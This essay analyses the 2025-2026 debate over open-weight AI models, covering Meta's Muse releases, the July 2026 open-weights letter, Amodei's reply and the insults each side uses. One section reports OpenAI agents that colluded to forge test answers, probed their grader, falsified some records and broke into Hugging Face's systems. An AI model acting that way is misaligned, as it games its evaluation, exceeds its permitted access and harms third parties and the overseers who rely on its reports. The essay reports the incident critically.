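Zuckerberg published another essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities, and Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal version. He still wrote that Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible, but he now expected "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its releases.

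Meta had expressed similar caution earlier. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, three months before the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of risk thresholds under which it would not release a model that it judged to be high-risk. It has since revised the framework and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The 2024 letter mentioned safety testing before release but gave readers little reason to expect that Meta would soon withhold its best models.

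On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg also gave a reason unrelated to safety. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. A year earlier, he had argued that competitors would gain little.

The essay also changed who was supposed to benefit. The 2024 letter addressed developers, who would control a copy of the model. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote about people using a personal assistant, perhaps through glasses that capture what the wearer sees. Such an assistant could empower its users even if Meta did not release the model's weights.

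### Which Muse models Meta released

Meta's new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a closed model and a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outsiders could not yet buy access and only selected partners could try it in a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

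In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter defending open weights, and on August 10 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer. Meta made some later Muse releases open and others closed.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights | How people could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Withheld | Meta's apps, and a preview for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Published | Download, under a standard open-source license |
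| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Withheld | Paid interface and Meta's coding product |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Withheld | Meta's coding product, and for Wonder also a paid interface |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Published | Download, under Meta's own license, or through other companies |

Meta designed Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The programmer Simon Willison called its license "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" (*Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Muse Spark Open is much bigger, with 816 billion parameters. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had been selling with closed weights since August (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*). Version 1.3 was already out when Meta released the weights.

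Meta justified opening Muse Spark by arguing that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home", and that open models help safety research across the field. Running Muse Spark at home would require two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta also wrote that it wanted everyone "to have access to the best models". Three days before, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), it had introduced Wonder and Wonder Full as its most capable models, which it offered only through its own services.

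Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework. Lambert estimated that the extra safety training lowered the model's score by only one point on a widely used index of AI performance.

### The argument from balance of power

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Meta released Glimmer. "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," he wrote, Meta would resume releasing "some" open-source models. This wording suggests that Meta had paused because it was rebuilding its AI work. He did not explain in the essay how Meta would choose which models to open, but he promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them.

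The essay extends the 2024 claim about large and small actors into a general theory of safety. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems. He concludes that safety comes from spreading superintelligence widely enough for people to check each other, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to keep powerful models to themselves.

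The two examples depend on different conditions. The lawyers make trials fairer only if they are about equally good, but Zuckerberg also proposed auctioning extra computing power, so a rich litigant could buy more legal work from the same model. His security argument, by contrast, relied on inequality. Defenders would have more computing power than attackers, and "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". In 2024, his argument was that large actors could check small ones because everyone had similar models. The new argument is more plausible, but it depends partly on somebody withholding the best models for a time. Zuckerberg accordingly proposed giving the American government early copies of models while companies were still training them.

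He admitted that history offers little guidance on biological weapons. He suggested controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of new treatments, and adjusting the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. A company could make such an adjustment to a closed model the same day, but it could not recall weights it had already released, even if the harmful cases convinced it that the release had been a mistake.

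The argument also supports wide access more than it supports open weights. A free app for billions of people would satisfy most of it. Open weights matter here mainly because an app's owner can change the terms or shut it down. In a response to *The Future is for Everyone*, Jeremy Daly objected that Zuckerberg offered a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could instead regulate dangerous uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, or pay for public research.

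### Whether Meta's conduct counts against its argument

Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, found the August essay self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, which it considers vital for preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything. The group was right to judge the argument separately from Meta's motives, because a company can sincerely believe a bad argument or abandon a good one when acting on it becomes expensive. Meta's motives do not affect whether outside inspection finds more faults or whether closed companies can keep out Chinese spies.

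Some of the claims in the 2024 letter were about Meta, however, and its conduct is good evidence about those. The letter's assurance that selling access to models was not Meta's business no longer holds. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for customers who let Meta train on their data. Other customers pay 12.5 times as much, or $1.25. Meta also has a commercial interest in Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, a company that deploys it and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate license, and other developers use similar terms to collect a share of what companies earn by reselling access to their models. Meta now has the same financial reason to keep models closed that Zuckerberg saw in his rivals. This doesn't make open models less safe, but developers have less reason to rely on Meta to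 release the next one.

Meta may have withheld Wonder because it now thinks that releasing its strongest models would be dangerous, which would count against the 2024 claim that open models are safer. Or it may simply want to sell Wonder. Zuckerberg gave both kinds of reason in July 2025, and both fit what Meta has done since, so it is hard to tell what the closed models show about safety. Test results showing that a withheld model was too dangerous to publish would favor the safety explanation, while a model that stayed closed after passing the same tests would favor the commercial one.

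Zuckerberg's texts conflict most clearly over the value of a lead. In 2024 he argued that Meta would lose little by giving a model away, because competition kept rivals close behind anyway. In *The Future is for Everyone* he wrote that competition makes even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". Both could be true of Meta at different times, since a company that is behind has less to lose by sharing. But if two months matter that much, people who must wait for an older model's weights lack much of the power that Zuckerberg says everyone should have.

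He also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later Meta extended the conditions of the Muse Spark Open license to the model's outputs, and Lambert found it legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on them.

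## The July 2026 open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The Trump administration was then considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on July 27 with *Our position on open-weights models*. Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the dispute suggested, since they all reject a ban on open weights and accept that a developer cannot take back released weights.

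### How the signatories frame the issue

The signatories begin in the 1980s, when the pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would improve only if companies tightly controlled their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, they write, and the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. They thus present readers with two options after saying which one worked for software. They are more careful with labels than Zuckerberg was in 2024, calling the models open-weight and keeping "open source" for software, but the comparison still associates the models with the software's good reputation.

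The signatories' main contrast is between gains that are "broadly shared" and gains "concentrated in a few hands". In Entman's terms, concentration is the problem, a small number of closed developers are the cause, and an open ecosystem is the remedy. The signatories never use the word "democratization", and the sharing they describe is mostly commercial. Start-ups, hospitals and farms would get cheaper models that they can adapt. The signatories expect competition to then spread the benefits, and they don't propose redistributing profits or giving the public a say in how companies build AI.

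They also promise sovereignty, which in the letter means that a company doesn't depend on a single supplier and, presumably, that the United States doesn't depend on other countries. An American hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines has the first kind of sovereignty but still relies on a Chinese company for the next version. Kyle Chan of Brookings observed in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. The signatories avoid this difficulty by never mentioning China. Lichtenberg pointed out in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) that President Xi had appealed to openness in much the same way a week earlier.

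The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They offer no way to regain that control, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. This argument again depends on marginal risk, since it fails if the release gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

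The signatories then argue that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to AI safety. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* called this their boldest move, because it turns the closed developers' own safety argument against them. The signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that an economy that relies on a few of them has a few single points of failure. The point about detection favors open weights, but the point about single points of failure mainly favors having many developers, some of which could keep their models closed.

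They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". By the time a harm has been demonstrated, it may be too late to recall an open-weight model. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust once harmful cases appeared has the same problem.

### How Amodei changes the question

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described that month's essays and letters as competing theories of danger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, feared a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. But Amodei also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

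Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, could build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and Amodei thinks the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His secondary concern is that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models could have dangerous goals. On this second concern, he grants that open weights may be riskier, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

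Amodei recommends three other policies:

- **Chips:** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smugglers. China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers without them.
- **Distillation:** The government should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
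- **Testing:** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives some support to the first policy. The firm considers computing power the only thing governments can realistically control, because chips are scarce and traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

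Whether a model is open or closed matters less in this account, but it still matters for testing. If an open model and a closed one both turn out to be good at designing viruses, only the closed model's developer can keep blocking such requests after release. A test that treats open and closed models alike could therefore keep more of the open ones off the market, depending on what the law requires of a model that fails. Amodei doesn't specify this in the main text of his post. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. Without China's cooperation, an American testing rule would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

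### Point by point

| Issue | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access and customers' control | Open weights increase both | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights strengthen it | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Recalling released weights | The developer has lost control of them | Agrees |
| Banning open weights | The wrong response to the risks | Agrees |
| Distillation | A normal technique, so act only against unlawful extraction | Act against industrial-scale operations |
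| When to impose safety rules | When someone has demonstrated a harm | Before release, through mandatory tests |
| Chip sales to China | No position | Stop them |
| Developing safeguards | Open weights help | Not necessarily |
| Attackers and defenders | Open weights strengthen defense | Attackers may gain more |

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree less about distillation than he suggests. He endorses their call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and says he proposes the same measure. But they want to protect a useful technique from overbroad rules, and he wants to stop particular companies from using it. Existing law doesn't settle the disagreement because, according to Mishcon de Reya, none of the usual legal categories fits distillation cleanly. Breach of contract comes closest, but a developer's terms of service do not bind people who never accepted them.

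Amodei also rejects two claims that are stronger than anything in the letter. He denies that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote that open weights allow many people to develop safeguards and that they broaden defense, but did not compare the gains of defenders with those of attackers. Their case against restrictions still needs such a comparison, because the benefit to defenders is a weak argument for open weights if attackers benefit more.

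### What evidence would settle the two claims

Both sides may be partly right about safeguards. Open weights probably help researchers develop safeguards, but they also let anyone try to train those safeguards away. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, Amodei quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on this point in a footnote.

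Researchers could test the part about invention by tracing how many of the protections now in use came from work on open weights. They could test whether safeguards last by giving skilled teams a fixed budget to remove the protections from an open-weight model, then measuring how much of its dangerous ability returns. Amodei cites work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open weights safer. His objection will be much weaker if methods like that withstand determined attempts to undo them.

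The best-known evidence about defenders comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, so it ran open models itself. It used one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, to review more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

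This is a good example of a defender who needed open weights that day. It doesn't show that defenders gain more overall, because nobody has counted the attackers the same models might help. A closed developer could also have solved the problem by loosening its restrictions for approved defenders. Mishcon de Reya favors this kind of tiered access, and Anthropic already gives some organizations early use of its cyber models through Project Glasswing.

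A fair test of how a capable open model affects computer security would measure how much faster attackers exploited new flaws after its release, how much faster defenders repaired them, and how many people on each side could have used a closed model instead. The result may depend on how strong the model is. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests, so a year without harm from Kimi K3 would be little evidence that a stronger successor is safe.

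Amodei uses the example of biology, where he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Testing this would require controlled studies of how much further people get with a model than without one, along with realistic estimates of how long it takes to make and distribute a vaccine. Defenders might have the advantage in software and attackers in biology, in which case no general claim about open weights would be true.

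Amodei wants to answer these questions by testing models before release, but testing can answer only some of them. A test can show that a model finds security flaws, but not who will use the model first or how long hospitals will take to install the fixes.

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The first 25 signatories included chipmakers, server manufacturers, cloud companies, security firms and investors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that the model developers among them already published weights, although one of them, Meta, was keeping its newest model closed at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first 25.

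OpenAI had signed the letter by July 25, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google signed the same weekend. Amazon's cloud division announced on July 28, Australian time, that it had signed. PPC Land counted 77 signatories around then. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the number as 235 on August 2, and Microsoft, which hosts a copy of the letter, put it at more than 270 on August 3.

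OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, and Amazon's cloud business hosts both open and closed ones, but signing required little of these companies. The signatories ask the government for support such as computing power for start-ups and shared training data, but they don't ask any developer to publish a model. They suggest keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems, which leaves plenty of business for companies that sell them. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud division, said parts of the letter "need further definition over time", as How reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models*. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that technology companies opposed new restrictions, but weaker evidence that they all think openness makes AI safer.

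Critics attributed commercial motives to nearly everyone involved. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote that she did not believe any of the executives. Nvidia gains customers when more companies run their own models, and those customers may become more important to it as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper. Forlini suggested that OpenAI mainly wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies may offer.

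OpenAI's position is especially unclear. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If so, OpenAI signed a public letter against such restrictions while privately asking for some of them. Amodei denied that Anthropic had lobbied, in remarks covered by Fox Business' *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp*.

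The investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign to the competition that open weights create. The company also had a grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His rejection of a ban is only modest evidence for this claim, since limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Mandatory testing could favor Anthropic too, because a rich company can afford it more easily than a small team. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure, but that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold by themselves.

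The Next Web also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most powerful models, and Anthropic objected that other models offered the same capability. The signatories made a similar argument against restricting open weights in July. The criticism was published before Amodei's reply and looks weaker after it, because he also thinks a ban on Chinese models would fail to stop the people it should. Wanting to sell access to a model is also consistent with objecting to the release of weights that anyone can copy.

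### The White House's decisions

The administration backed away from tough measures, at least for a time, after the industry protested, according to the New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In early August, the administration completed a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit closed models for review. Axios reported that the framework explicitly left released open models unrestricted. This suited the signatories better than it suited Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both kinds of model. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist.

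Nobody can tell from the wording of the two texts whether either one influenced these decisions. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta were also making their case in private calls and messages, and nearly 200 start-ups had appealed to the White House the day before the letter. Xi was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no harsh measures before then. The administration had also considered restricting Chinese models several times before the letter, and PPC Land reports that officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped every attempt.

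## "Doomers", "science fiction" and "incumbents": labels for opponents

The July 2026 letter in defense of open weights contained no insults, but people who took its side in interviews and on social media did use insulting names for their opponents, most of which date from 2023 or earlier. Some of these labels imply that the danger their opponents warn about is imaginary. Others describe the people who believe in the danger, or point to who profits from their warnings. Any of these labels may be accurate, but only the first kind, if accurate, would show that the warnings are wrong.

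### Catastrophe as science fiction

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). That October he told the Financial Times that people had learned this fear from science fiction. According to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he argued that AI models were still less intelligent than a cat and did not think an intelligent machine would necessarily want to dominate anyone.

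The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same case at greater length that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He traced the fear of AI back through the *Terminator* films and *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus, and called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He also complained that nobody had said what evidence would prove the warnings false.

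That complaint is the strongest part of the argument. A government that restricts a technology should know what evidence would show the restriction to be unnecessary, and in 2023 most warnings about AI escaping human control were predictions about systems that did not exist yet. The origin of the fear matters less, since novelists sometimes write about things that later happen. The point that AI isn't alive is the weakest, since a chess program isn't alive either but reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. Safety depends mainly on what a system does when someone gives it a task and whether anyone can stop it. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises "infinitely compassionate" AI tutors when he describes the benefits but sees only code when he turns to the dangers.

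Andreessen called some of the dangers fiction, but he agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense. This concession is important in the debate about open models because critics of those models worry at least as much about misuse as about machines that act on their own.

Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, disputes the danger of misuse in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He argues that the main obstacle for people who want biological weapons is a lack of practical skill, laboratories and materials, which a model's text cannot supply. This argument answers the warning about misuse directly, and researchers can test it. He also writes that fear of AI catastrophe is "a niche view within Silicon Valley",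 but how many people hold a view is weak evidence of whether it is true.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was still using the label in July 2026. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he urged Washington not to let "science fiction" influence policy or restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialized. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense".

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

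A milder version of one such scenario had happened that month, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

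OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, intending each to work alone. Many received tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared system, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the answers. But they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject a forgery, so they began to study the grader and look for ways to falsify the records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to collect information for the group.

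About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the others. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

Andreessen had asked for a testable hypothesis. One candidate is that AI systems will break their operators' rules to get a high score, and that the operators may not notice. OpenAI's agents did this, and whether the agents had goals in Andreessen's sense makes no practical difference to Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so this was not an isolated event. It is therefore no longer fair to describe AI systems that work together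 against their operators' restrictions as "science fiction".

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could end humanity. It doesn't refute LeCun's point about domination, because these agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators found that about 7% of the agents whose records they read had falsified some entries, but all the examples were small trials.

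The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and used AI agents that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact what they published. They did not study whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had good reasons to play the incident down but has acknowledged the attack in its own report, which gives another source to readers who might discount the researchers' report because they regard safety researchers as doomers.

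This provides little evidence about open release, because the models involved were closed. OpenAI's technical report describes the main one as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Supporters of open weights can point out that OpenAI kept the weights secret and still lost control of the agents. Opponents can answer that a closed developer can at least take a model out of service. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use the prototype, and no developer could cut off access to a model that strangers had already downloaded. Both points are right, and weighing them would require measuring how often open-weight models behave this way when ordinary people use them, and how much damage they do before anyone stops them.

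### Doomers, cults and God complexes

The word "doomer" was already in use when Andreessen wrote his essay, which links to an article describing the mathematician Norbert Wiener as the original AI doomer. Andreessen used it for people who fear extinction, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect AI to take jobs. These groups often disagree. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, has long criticized the harm that technology companies do now. But according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), she called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech uses to promote its products.

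Andreessen went further than Whittaker and called the movement a cult. He compared it to religious groups that expect a disaster to transform the world and reward the faithful. He also wrote that professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

Questioning opponents' motives has a reasonable basis. Most people can't judge technical claims about AI, so they go by what experts think. But if an organization hires people who already believe in a danger and pays them to study it, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. That is a good reason not to settle the question by counting experts, but it doesn't justify ignoring their arguments or the records of what an AI system did. Andreessen himself wrote that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", although he returned to their motives a few pages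 later.

The charge also fits some believers badly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to such accusations in 2023 by saying that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, a decision that money can hardly explain.

In 2026, Huang objected mostly to the effects of the warnings. In January he called the "doomer narrative" "extremely hurtful", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He argued that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, people are too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). But he also acknowledged that "a lot of very sensible things are being said", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*.

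Huang's best-known remark came in April, on a podcast from a Washington think tank. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) reported that he was talking about chief executives who predict mass unemployment. He paraphrased a forecast by Amodei without naming him. Huang said such people "adopt a God complex" once they become chief executives and think they know everything. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reported Huang's worry that the United States will not have enough engineers if warnings put graduates off software engineering.

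Even a correct warning can do harm, so Huang's point is worth testing, preferably with polls and experiments rather than one executive's impressions. His evidence is limited. Ma cites hiring data showing rising demand for software engineers, which counts against the forecast of mass unemployment but doesn't show that the forecast scared anyone away. The remark about a God complex is a charge of overconfidence. Some predictions about AI are overconfident, and Huang's own prediction that talk of catastrophe is "complete nonsense" may be one of them.

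### Incumbents and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules to its own advantage. The investor Bill Gurley applied the idea to AI in September 2023, saying that "the incumbents" were "spreading a negative open-source message" in their meetings with the government because they knew open source was their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023).

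Andreessen had already explained how this might work with an old theory about "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they believed drink was destroying society, while bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In AI, according to Andreessen, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right".

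The regulatory capture argument is separate from the claim that the danger is fiction, because rules can protect rich companies even if everyone who asks for them is sincere and the danger is real. Small firms find mandatory tests harder to afford, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot obey a rule that requires it to monitor every user. This is a strong argument for writing rules carefully, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is small.

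In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made a stronger accusation. He told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, as Business Insider reported. In a post covered by Futurism, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was gentler with Hinton, casting him as what Andreessen would call a Baptist by saying that Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research.

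OpenAI has provided some evidence for this suspicion. In 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for sharing less of its work, Fortune reported. But he also said that open-sourcing extremely powerful AI would be a bad idea, and a company can have both a commercial motive and a real fear. His remark was also about what OpenAI published, not what it asked governments to do. Altman told lawmakers that May that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things".

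The lobbying record fits a modest version of the theory better than it fits Ng's. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders who called for regulation were also lobbying for rules that favored them, but that they did not all want the same rules. If large companies had invented the danger to get burdensome laws passed, they should have welcomed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. They may have been holding out for rules they had written themselves, but showing this would require evidence about which rules each company wanted.

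Companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate them. Most of the people who made the accusation had an interest of their own:

| Speaker | Accused | Own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, 2023 | Chief executives who want regulation | His firm invests in AI start-ups |
| Yann LeCun, 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Worked for Meta, which was releasing Llama |
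| David Sacks, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic, then the leading closed developers | Venture capitalist, and a White House adviser in 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | "Some of the companies" | Nvidia sells chips and has lobbied to sell more of them to China |

The accusers can have these interests and still be right. But a reader who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic might profit from them should dismiss the accusations for the same reason. Looking at what each side asks the government to do is a better approach.

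Sacks made the most prominent accusation on October 14, 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

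Nobody can tell from Clark's essay whether Anthropic had such a strategy, but the company's proposals are public. In June 2025, Huang said Amodei believed that AI was "so scary that only they should do it". An Anthropic spokesperson denied this and said Amodei had called for a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (2025). A duty to disclose what a model can do costs its developer fairly little and doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights, so it would be a poor way to shut out rivals. Sacks has a stronger case against the mandatory tests Amodei proposed in July 2026, because some open models might fail them.

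That month, after leaving his White House job, Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. He also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for training on other people's work without permission while objecting when others train on Claude's outputs. Anthropic may well be inconsistent about copying, but that does not affect whether a model is dangerous.

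### "AI communism" and other labels for the open side

Critics of open models use labels too. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned of "full AI communism", meaning a world in which AI would be a "public good" instead of a market product. Fierce Network reported that he also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". "Decelerationist" is usually an insult for people who want to slow AI down, so Ball was using a label for doomers against the people who normally apply it. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, replied that this was "a stupid thing to say".

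Ball's remark suggests a serious economic argument. If anyone can copy the best models for free, their developers may not earn back the cost of training them. Private investors would then stop funding new models, and either governments would have to pay for them or progress would slow. The word "communism" only adds an association with the Soviet Union and China. Amodei used "a public good" as praise, so the phrase alone isn't evidence of a problem.

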